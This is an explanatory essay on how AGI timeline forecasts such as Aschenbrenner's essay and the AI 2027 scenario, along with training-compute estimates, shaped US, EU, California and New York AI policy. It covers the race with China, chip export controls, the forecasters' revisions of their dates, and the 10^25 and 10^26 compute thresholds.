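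The evidence that Aschenbrenner influenced the Commission is weak. He too had predicted a government AGI project, and the Commission finished its text on 11 October 2024, four months after his essay. But the chapter drew on a hearing held in February 2024, before the essay appeared, and Kuiken did not mention Aschenbrenner in the interview. The safest reading is that the Commission took its goal from talk of AGI and its sense of urgency from China.

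The recommendation made little progress at first. When Axios spoke to Kuiken, commissioners were still circulating the report and Congress was busy with its budget bill. By March 2026, staff at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had a different concern. Their working paper *Two Loops* (2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but warned that controls on training compute might not be enough. Chinese manufacturers can run open models, which anyone can download, on modest hardware and collect industrial data as they do so. A country could gain a great deal that way without being first to AGI.

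### What Biden's adviser said the government knew

In March 2025 the columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been the top adviser on AI in Biden's White House. Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, summarised Buchanan's view as being that transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. Buchanan had left office two months before the interview and was giving his own expectation, not a finding that government agencies had agreed on. The episode's title, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), therefore overstates what the interview establishes.

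Buchanan is nonetheless the strongest case here of a senior official who believed in a short timeline. He told Klein that the Biden team had been building a foundation for something that would come after they left, and that their successors would have to deal with it for the sake of national security and the economy. About a third of the interview covered the race with China.

Klein was frustrated that people who predicted the most transformative technology in history within two or three years had so little to propose when he asked what to do about it. Lee makes the same complaint in the title. An adviser can be convinced by a forecast and still not know which policy to choose, and Buchanan's account fits conceptual use better than instrumental use.

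As an academic in 2020, Buchanan wrote that modern AI rests on algorithms, data and computing power, and that governments could build strategy around each. That view gives an official a reason to control chips whether or not AGI is close. The expectation of AGI before 2030 made the chip controls he already favoured look more valuable.

### Two companies write to the White House

That same month, the Trump administration was collecting public comments for its AI Action Plan, and thousands of people and organisations replied. Anthropic wrote near the start of its submission that it expected "powerful AI", able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It asked for tighter chip controls, government testing of models for national security dangers, stronger security at AI companies and 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by 2027.

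The power request depends directly on the forecast, since nobody would ask for that much electricity within two years for a technology expected in twenty. Anthropic also needs electricity and competes with Chinese laboratories, so the forecast supported its interests. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it gave officials reason to seek confirmation from someone without a stake in it.

OpenAI told the White House that American industry was approaching AGI and that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, but it gave no year for AGI. The 2030 goal comes from a plan that Beijing published in 2017. OpenAI then used the race to support requests that had little to do with AGI's timing, including relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train models on copyrighted work. An AI company would have wanted the copyright ruling even without a forecast of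 AGI by 2027. OpenAI argued that if Chinese developers could use copyrighted material and Americans could not, the race would be effectively over.

The White House published the Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It gives no year for AGI's arrival. Its introduction justifies the race on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Some of its measures resemble ones Anthropic had requested, such as government evaluation of the most capable models and ways to check where exported chips end up, but many other groups had asked for similar things.

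The plan gave no date, although its lead writer, Dean Ball, later told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. Ball opposed basing policy on such forecasts. He thought that public policy demands more certainty than private bets do, because a government imposes its guess on millions of people, and that democratic governments are supposed to react to events. He made exceptions for well-defined dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and for transparency rules that would help in almost any future.

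### The rivalry came first

China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in July 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo beat the top Chinese player at Go. The United States restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in May 2019. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The Commerce Department imposed broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. ChatGPT came out the following month, and Aschenbrenner's essay came out more than a year and a half later.

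The officials who brought in those controls talked mostly about military modernisation, supercomputers and weapons. They may also have been thinking about AI's growing use of compute, and a compute trend is a kind of forecast. But no public document from 2022 bases the controls on a predicted date for AGI.

Many Trump administration officials wanted to race China even though they doubted that powerful AI was close. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that in early 2025 they commonly thought fears about AI's capabilities were greatly overstated. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, complained of a "doomer industrial complex". Yet in June 2025 he said that Trump had ordered in his first week that the United States must win the AI race (Mintz (2025), a law firm's newsletter). He also said that China was perhaps three to six months behind, and he based his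 urgency on that gap without giving a date for AGI.

The administration's decisions on chips are even harder to reconcile with the argument. Axios reported that Trump, like Biden, saw beating China to superhuman AI as an existential battle. A government that believed this and expected AGI by 2027 would keep its advanced chips out of China. In April 2025 the administration did restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it relented in July, about a week before it published the Action Plan. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Officials defended such sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That strategy suits a long contest for market share, but it makes very little sense if a decisive AI system is two years away.

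The forecasts mainly gave an open-ended rivalry an end point. Export controls and subsidies had been about staying ahead, which a country can do indefinitely. Getting to AGI first happens only once, and people who see the rivalry that way propose different policies, such as a national crash programme or military-grade security for private laboratories. The forecasts' influence shows most clearly in these proposals, though governments were slower to adopt them than to adopt the language of the race.

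The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that under both Biden and Trump the government acted as "chief enabler" of American companies in a race to AGI, and that the race gave officials an excuse not to deal with the harms of existing AI. The charge is plausible for subsidies and deregulation, which the industry wanted anyway. It explains the chip controls less well, since Nvidia spent years opposing them.

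Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, foresaw both outcomes. When he first read Aschenbrenner's essay, he imagined that a general or security official would decide it required action. By October 2025, he told Goldman, he worried that people in Washington who wanted to accelerate at all costs would use the essay whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them.

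### Would a later date change the policy?

Two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the legal scholar Trent Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by Lawfare, that the case for racing depended mostly on the predicted date of AGI. If leaders believe that a contest for survival will end within three years, they can justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories, shutting out foreign researchers and banning some large models. With ten more years, he argued, those measures become unnecessary, and there is time for safety research and for building trust between governments. A forecast ten years later would still have been early by the standards of the field, because AI researchers surveyed at the time expected their own work to be automated around 2060.

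Kannegieter also gave reasons to expect the delay, some of which are now out of date. He cited the ARC benchmark of abstract puzzles, on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 against a human average of 84%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, has since verified scores of around 98% on that first version, so the benchmark is no longer evidence against early dates. The new scores don't affect his conditional argument about what a government should do if AGI arrives later.

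The usual reply is that preparation takes years. Suppose a secure data centre with its own power supply takes six years to plan and build, and the median forecast for AGI is ten years away. A government relying on the median could wait four years before starting. But if the forecast also gives a one-in-four chance of AGI within six years, any delay leaves at least that chance of AGI arriving before the centre is ready. Kuiken's demand that Washington act before the intelligence agencies report a surprise is a version of this reply. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice-chair, told Axios he would worry about being "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

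This is a good reason to start building and to secure model weights, which are worth protecting from any thief on almost any timeline. It is a much weaker reason for a crash programme, because spending heavily and giving up safeguards to save months is justified only if AGI is near. A crash programme may also prompt the Chinese effort used to justify it. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, complained to Goldman that talk of a race to AGI becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. A Chinese official who had shown little interest in AGI would have reason to reconsider after reading that the United States was planning a Manhattan Project for it.

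A later date for AGI could weaken the case for milder measures such as export controls. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission acknowledged that the controls had pushed China's chip industry to develop faster. This hardly matters if AGI is three years away, because Chinese factories can't catch up in time, but if it is twenty years away, the controls may have helped create the competitor they were supposed to hold back.

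A forecast of early AGI doesn't always favour racing. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AGI within a few years of Aschenbrenner's date, yet in both endings of *AI 2027* the United States and China make a deal. They disagreed with him less about timing than about whether the winning country could control its AGI. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control, he said there were risks to confront along the way, but that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government.

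## What happened when the forecasters moved their dates?

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He was referring to people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, and said they had counted on a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its competitors far behind and quickly becomes a godlike superintelligence. He thought the latest models showed the opposite. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted his statement in full and agreed with it in a post titled *David Sacks is correct*.

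Sacks did not name *AI 2027*, but it was the best-known forecast of a rapid take-off, so it is fair to check his reasons against its text.

### What Sacks got right and wrong

The mid-2025 chapter by Kokotajlo and colleagues, "Stumbling Agents", describes AI agents that bungle tasks, cost hundreds of dollars a month and struggle to find users. Their take-off runs through 2027. A modest model release in August 2025 was therefore close to what they had written, and it could not show that the take-off would fail to happen, though it could show that progress was running behind schedule, which was reasonable to suspect that summer.

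Sacks's best point was that the leading models were clustering around similar scores, and here he had noticed a real error in the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues had imagined OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the forecasters checked their own predictions, put the actual gap between the top American companies at zero to two months.

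A close race in 2025 is weak evidence against a take-off in 2027, because a short lead grows into a long one only when AI greatly speeds up research. At a speed-up of 1.5 times, the scenario's figure for early 2026, a two-month lead gives one extra month of progress, too little to notice. Competing models should look alike until the speed-up is large.

The close race is also less reassuring than Sacks suggested, because the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* depends on the leading company having a few months to spend on safety. A company with a rival six weeks behind has less time than that.

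Sacks added that companies kept leapfrogging one another, which he said should be impossible in a rapid take-off. That is true once a take-off has started. *AI 2027* could not show this leapfrogging because it uses a single fictional company as the leader, to avoid singling out a real firm.

He also said that models were specialising, in coding or maths or personality, and that none was becoming all-knowing. OpenBrain specialises too: its late-2025 model is "good at many things but great at helping with AI research", and the take-off requires only that one ability. In their grading, the forecasters found that real models fell short here, helping a good deal with coding but much less with the rest of AI research.

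Two more of Sacks's observations were accurate but don't bear much on the question. He said models still needed people to set their goals and check their work, but so do the scenario's 2025 agents, which take instructions over Slack. He also said open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, which matters a great deal to AI buyers. But the scenario's take-off happens inside one company's research department, where the best model matters more than the cheapest.

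Sacks was more careful further down. He called the situation "Goldilocks" but warned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Axios headlined its article *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*.

GPT-5 probably didn't change his mind, since he had already been complaining about a "doomer industrial complex". His case didn't depend on failed forecasts either. At Davos in January 2026, he called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and said that 1,200 state AI laws could make America lose the race. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that his evidence was a Stanford survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans saw AI as more beneficial than harmful.

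### "Officially postponed"

Meanwhile the forecasters were pushing back their dates. The AI Futures Project later published a history of its two main authors' median forecasts for when AGI would arrive, with AGI here meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
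| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland said he changed his date in July because the team had corrected mistakes in its forecasting model and because a METR trial had found that experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools.

In November Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of claims that AGI is near, reported this in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out. He now argued that the United States had built its "entire national policy (such as it is)" on an idea with no sound analysis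 behind it, and that the White House took its cues from podcasts that would not let him reply.

Marcus also wrote that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, had taken note and was angry at having been sold a bill of goods. That is Marcus's description of Krishnan's reaction, and Marcus had a point to make. Still, Krishnan was a significant reader. He had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before Sacks recruited him, and he helped to draft the AI Action Plan. (The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a hostile watchdog group, sets out his career.)

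Even if Krishnan did feel cheated, it is difficult to identify a policy he had based on the forecast. In September 2025 he said the Action Plan had three aims: building data centres and power supplies, giving American companies the resources to lead, and getting the world to use American AI. He defended selling chips to China as a way to gain market share. None of these positions depends on AGI arriving by 2027. His boss had publicly dismissed the idea of a rapid take-off three months before Kokotajlo's post.

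Marcus's charge against national policy fails for the same reason. Podcasts may have spread the scenario, as he says, but Vance, the only official known to have read it, said he had not listened to the podcast.

Marcus also drew too firm a conclusion from the new dates. He wrote that "AGI is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term" and counted Kokotajlo as an ally in thinking it unlikely this decade. But Kokotajlo's median of 2030 implies about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of that year, and a substantial chance before Trump leaves office in January 2029. Marcus may turn out to be right about Trump's term, but Kokotajlo's forecast doesn't support his certainty.

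Newspapers reported the change after the group published a new forecasting model on the last day of 2025. The Irish Examiner ran a version of the story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article said the forecast for fully autonomous coding had slipped from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. It also mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had always had longer timelines. It quoted Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, as saying that many other people had pushed back their own dates during 2025 as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were.

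On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction that named the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, among others. The group said reporters had made it sound certain about 2027, and had compared an old mode (the most likely date) with the output of a new model run on median settings. Several articles had also treated Lifland's settings, which the group's website showed by default, as Kokotajlo's view.

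The mix-up made the delay look much bigger. Comparing the title with the new date for superintelligence suggested a slip of seven years, while Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by between two and three. But the press was right that the forecasts had moved later. A shift of more than two years is large for nine months, and Lifland's median had moved by almost four.

### What a modal year does in a title

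Some of this reaction was bound to happen. Even when a forecast is good, AGI will probably arrive later than the forecast's most likely year. AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades from now, so the distribution of dates is skewed, with the median well after the most likely year.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures and counts when AGI arrives in each.

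| Year AGI arrives | Futures | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 6 |
| 2027 | 14 | 20 |
| 2028 | 12 | 32 |
| 2029 | 9 | 41 |
| 2030 | 7 | 48 |
| 2031 | 6 | 54 |
| 2032 | 5 | 59 |
| 2033 | 5 | 64 |
| Later or never | 36 | 100 |

A hypothetical forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but her median is 2031. If she sets a story in 2027 and puts that year in the title, her own forecast implies an 80% chance that the year will end without AGI and her critics will say she was wrong.

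Suppose this happens and she learns nothing else. She crosses out the 20 futures that didn't occur and is left with 80. The halfway point of those is the 40th, which falls in 2033, so her median is now two years later, even though she hasn't changed her mind about AI. Her estimate of the chance of AGI in 2028 has gone up, from 12 in 100 to 12 in 80, or 15%. A newspaper could truthfully report that she had delayed her forecast, and an official who read it and relaxed would do so just as the coming year became riskier.

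Kokotajlo's 2025 revisions were not harmless in this way, since only a few months had passed and he had seen evidence of slower progress. But an official who knows only the title can't tell the two kinds of revision apart.

### The dates move forward again

In February 2026 the forecasters compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025 and estimated that the quantities they could measure were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

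In the scenario, coding is close to fully automated about 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives after about 33. At 65% of that pace, these milestones would take roughly 32 and 51 months, which puts the take-off between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for that they arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The forecasters' individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. They had predicted that by mid-2025 the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. METR's time horizons were on pace with a typical run of the forecasters' own model, but at about two-thirds of the pace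 in the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

The 65% is the forecasters' own assessment of their work, and it depends on how they average. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, whereas averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. Their choice is easier to trust because the lower figure reflects worse on their forecasts.

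The AI Futures Project then shortened its forecasts in an update on 2 April 2026, under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* shortened them slightly more and raised the estimate of real-world progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo's own estimate was about 75%. If that pace continued, the Automated Coder, an AI that would let the leading company do without human programmers, would arrive in mid-2027.

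Some of the rise from 65% may come from a change in what the group counted, because it dropped older predictions from the August grading, including its missed predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of forecasting the Automated Coder, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed at the settings for all three, and the team conceded that it might have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views.

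The August grading also found that the scenario had predicted AI developments better than it had predicted a government's response to them. In the scenario, China's leaders "wake up" in mid-2026, merge the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring computing power. The authors saw no sign that this had happened.

### Did the officials notice?

Neither Sacks nor Krishnan appears to have publicly acknowledged that the forecasters had moved their dates forward again. At India's AI summit in 2026, Krishnan told the European Union to be "less focused on doomerism".

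He is also reported to have called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and disproved, and one account places the remark in a Financial Times interview after he left the White House. If he said it in the summer of 2025, he was agreeing with Sacks at a time when the forecasters themselves were losing confidence in early dates. If he said it after leaving in June 2026, he was calling a forecast disproved at least two months after the forecasters had moved its dates earlier, and before 2027 had arrived.

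The silence may have innocent explanations. A forecaster who delays a predicted catastrophe makes a better headline than one who brings a median forward by some months, so Sacks and Krishnan may never have heard about the April update. They had less reason to comment on the August one. Krishnan had left, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Sacks was stepping back from day-to-day work. Washington's attention had also moved from forecasts to an existing model, Anthropic's Mythos.

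Even so, the pattern fits symbolic use. Officials who already doubted that AGI was near had a reason to mention the forecast when its date moved later, but not when it moved earlier again. If they had been using the forecast to decide what to do, the April update should have mattered to them as much as the November post.

### Was the date worth it?

Some of the sharpest complaints about the title came from people who are also worried about AI. They argued that putting a year in a title attracts attention now but later damages the credibility of everyone who warns about AI, including people who never named a date. If 2027 ends quietly, a minister who remembers the title will be slower to listen to the next warning, however good it is. Others disliked the title because it added to the industry's hype. Marcus made a similar complaint, that such stories work as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic.

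The authors replied that they had stated their uncertainty from the start. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* reproduces a footnote from the original front page, which explained that their median was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts" and that the story showed something like their mode. They later moved the footnote up to the title, and then added the notice of 22 November 2025.

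Lifland told AXRP that the team kept the year because moving the take-off would have meant a great deal of rewriting, much the same reason Alexander had given at launch. The team voted on possible titles, including "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which was listed with a web address that also contained 2027. A member who had ranked that title third said afterwards that it was the only option that would have been better.

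Their larger defence is that nobody can check a vague claim. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that concrete predictions "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right", and they have a point. Because the scenario had dates, people could call it late and the forecasters could put a number on how late it was. Sacks claimed that the rapid take-off prediction was wrong, but gave no date by which he would concede that it was right.

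This is a good defence of putting dates in the story, but a weaker one of putting a date in the title. The grading would have worked just as well under another name. The footnote reached people who read the page carefully, but many others met the scenario through a headline, such as the one over Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Some defenders of the title answer that nobody will hold the year against the authors if AI progress is dramatic enough by the end of 2027, and that calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped if it isn't. They may be right, but the later date would have given the authors two more years before officials could call the scenario disproved.

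## How did estimates of computing power become laws and energy plans?

Unlike the forecasts that Sacks and Marcus argued over, estimates of computing power have legal force. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, California and New York have used training compute, the total computation that goes into training a model, to decide which developers must report to the government, run tests or publish safety plans. To set the thresholds, drafters needed a rough idea of how much compute the best models had used and how much the next ones would use. Electricity planners have also used forecasts of growth in computing power to approve power plants and set prices.

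### How anyone knows the number

A developer can calculate its own training compute from its records, but outsiders have to estimate it. The best-known outside estimator is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, which keeps a public database of more than 3,000 AI systems.

The computing power used to train a model is easy to estimate if its developer has published the model's size and the amount of text it trained on. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model), for every token (a word or part of one) in the text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it needed 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or about 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI's list of large models has the same figure.

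If the developer has disclosed its chips instead, outsiders multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Many companies publish neither, so Epoch AI compares their models' test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, had used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the estimate based on its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly placed it above the European threshold.

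Journalists have often confused the total number of operations with a speed. Fortune (2023) and ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press report from 2024, both gave the EU threshold in operations per second. Because the threshold is a total, a developer with a small cluster can pass it by running the cluster for longer than a developer with a large one would need to.

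### Why the American line was 10^26

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of its safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster at that limit, running at full theoretical speed, would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

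The drafters cited no study for these numbers. The best account of the choice comes from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who attended a White House briefing before the release. According to Henshall's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023), Scharre said an official had explained that the threshold would exclude current models but probably include the next generation.

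That plan required an estimate of training compute and a trend in its growth. Epoch estimated that GPT-4 used about a fifth of 10^26 operations, which put it below the threshold. Epoch had also found that training compute doubled about every six months. A fivefold increase takes 2.3 doublings, or about 14 months, so a model following the trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would cross the threshold in about May 2024.

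This is good evidence of instrumental use, because an estimate of existing models' compute seems to have set a number in a presidential order. But the account is second-hand, and it names neither the official nor the source of the estimate the White House used. Any threshold between about 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 would also have excluded GPT-4, and 10^26 is the round number. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* calls the threshold arbitrary, which is true in this limited sense.

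The White House was already used to thinking about compute, since Buchanan had called it a basis for government strategy before he became an adviser there. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) records that scholars and AI companies had also supported a compute threshold.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, suggested that cloud companies should check who was using very large amounts of compute. Biden's order, issued the same month, closely matched this proposal. It told the Commerce Department to write rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. If officials got the idea from Egan and Heim, they must have heard it earlier, through drafts or conversations.

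Heim had also co-written the 2022 study behind Epoch's early figures for compute growth, so the same small group both measured the trend and advised governments on how to use it. This overlap is less worrying because anyone can check the data, but an official who consulted both Epoch and Heim was not getting two independent opinions.

### Did the trend keep its appointment?

Most estimates of growth in the training compute of leading models have been between four and five times a year. Starting from 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, the low and high ends of that range give quite different results after a few years.

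| Date | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 5× a year | Largest estimate for a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) |
| March 2024 | 8 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| March 2025 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3) |
| September 2025 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | About 5 × 10^26 (xAI's Grok 4) |

At five times a year from GPT-4, the trend reaches 10^26 after one year and 10^27 after a little under two and a half. The largest estimate in September 2025 was only about half of 10^27, which means growth of about 3.6 times a year since GPT-4. Six months earlier, the largest estimate had been almost exactly on trend, but only because of one company. Apart from Grok 3, the only model on Epoch AI's list with an estimate above 10^26 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, and Epoch marks that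 figure as speculative.

Biden's order ended before the "next generation" of models was released. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes, and xAI released Grok 3 the following month. By Epoch's estimates, no general-purpose model released while the order was in force had passed 10^26. The order also required companies to report training that was planned or under way, so the government may still have learned something about Grok 3 and others before their release.

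Biden had told the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept the 10^26 threshold, but the rule never took effect. Six months earlier, CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* had projected that training compute would reach about 1,000 times GPT-4's by the late 2020s or early 2030s. That is about 2 × 10^28, or 200 times the US threshold.

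### Europe's lower number

European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations about five weeks after Biden signed his order. *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (Open Future, 2023), which drew on press reports, described a compromise document on general-purpose models that included the threshold by 7 December 2023. Agence Europe reported that the agreed approach was close to one the European Commission had proposed to bridge the two sides. Under the AI Act, a model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

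The first complaint was that the European threshold was too high. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, wanted it to cover more models, and wrote on 9 December that only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two others exceeded it (Hacker, 2023). Within four months Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was arguing that it was too low. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated that a training run at the European threshold cost about $10.4 million, and one at the American threshold $104 million. Few companies had spent the larger amount, but many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that France's Mistral was among them. Epoch AI later estimated Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25, which supports his guess.

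Hacker counted models that already existed, while Clark counted companies that could afford to make one. Clark's method was the better guide to 2025 because the law would not apply to these models until that August.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, states that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models and uses Epoch's figures to put the cost of reaching it at tens of millions of euros. This shows that officials who administer the law read Epoch's work. Because the document came out more than a year after negotiators had settled the threshold, it can't show that the people who wrote the law did so too.

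The American and European thresholds also serve different purposes. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the American threshold was above the best existing models, to give the government early notice of new ones, while the European threshold covered the best models of the time. Either approach requires an estimate of how much computing power the best models used, so drafters relied on someone's figures, whether or not they named the source.

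### California and New York inherit the number

State legislators adopted the American figure. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their largest models for dangerous abilities. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and a later version also required that a model cost more than $100 million to train. At Clark's prices the two tests were nearly the same. But if chip prices had halved, a 10^26 model would have cost about $52 million and fallen outside the bill, so cost would soon have decided which models the bill covered.

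In a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener said the 10^26 threshold excluded models that existing evidence showed could not cause critical harm, ABC News reported. Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, objected that curing cancer might take a model of that size. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit arm, made the more serious criticism that there was no clear scientific support for using compute as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the bill, conceded that the thresholds were imperfect but thought that was a poor reason to do nothing.

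Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that rules covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, described compute as the most attractive cost-based threshold but recommended combining it with other measures.

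Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold. The experts could not have been the source of that number, because Wiener had used it 16 months before they reported. Their influence is easier to see in the law's reliance on published safety plans and incident reports. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although the experts had been wary of thresholds based on a developer's size.

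New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, also uses the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In October 2023 the threshold was about five times the computing power used to train the largest known model. If growth continues at the slower pace seen since GPT-4, the largest model will have used nearly 30 times the threshold when the law takes effect.

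That may not bother the legislators, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing, and a low threshold means every leading developer has to comply. But by then the reason the White House gave for the number, that no existing model had reached it, will be long out of date.

### Too many models, and one that may be too small

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models from twelve organisations at or above the European threshold, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Twelve of the 33 had estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 or less, so several could be below the threshold given ordinary estimation error. Eight had no numerical estimate, and Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources.

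Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford used Epoch AI's data in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) to forecast that, by the end of 2028, the number of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations will grow to between 103 and 306, and the number above 10^26 to between 45 and 148. Epoch AI concluded from its own projection that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

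Recital 111 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, allows for this by calling 10^25 an "initial threshold" to be adjusted for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because smaller companies can then reach it.

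Raising the European threshold in line with the largest models would exempt nearly everything that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had on the market in mid-2025. In December 2023 the threshold was half of GPT-4's compute. Half of Grok 4's compute would be 2.5 × 10^26, and only Grok 3 among the 33 models on Epoch's list is above that. A middle course is to cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, which the Oxford researchers expected to include about 14 to 16 new models a year. Experts and European governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

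GPT-5 raised a different problem. It did better on most tests than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but Epoch reported in September 2025 that it had probably used less training compute. OpenAI had started from a smaller base model and done more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback on its answers. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary, because OpenAI would eventually need larger training runs to keep improving.

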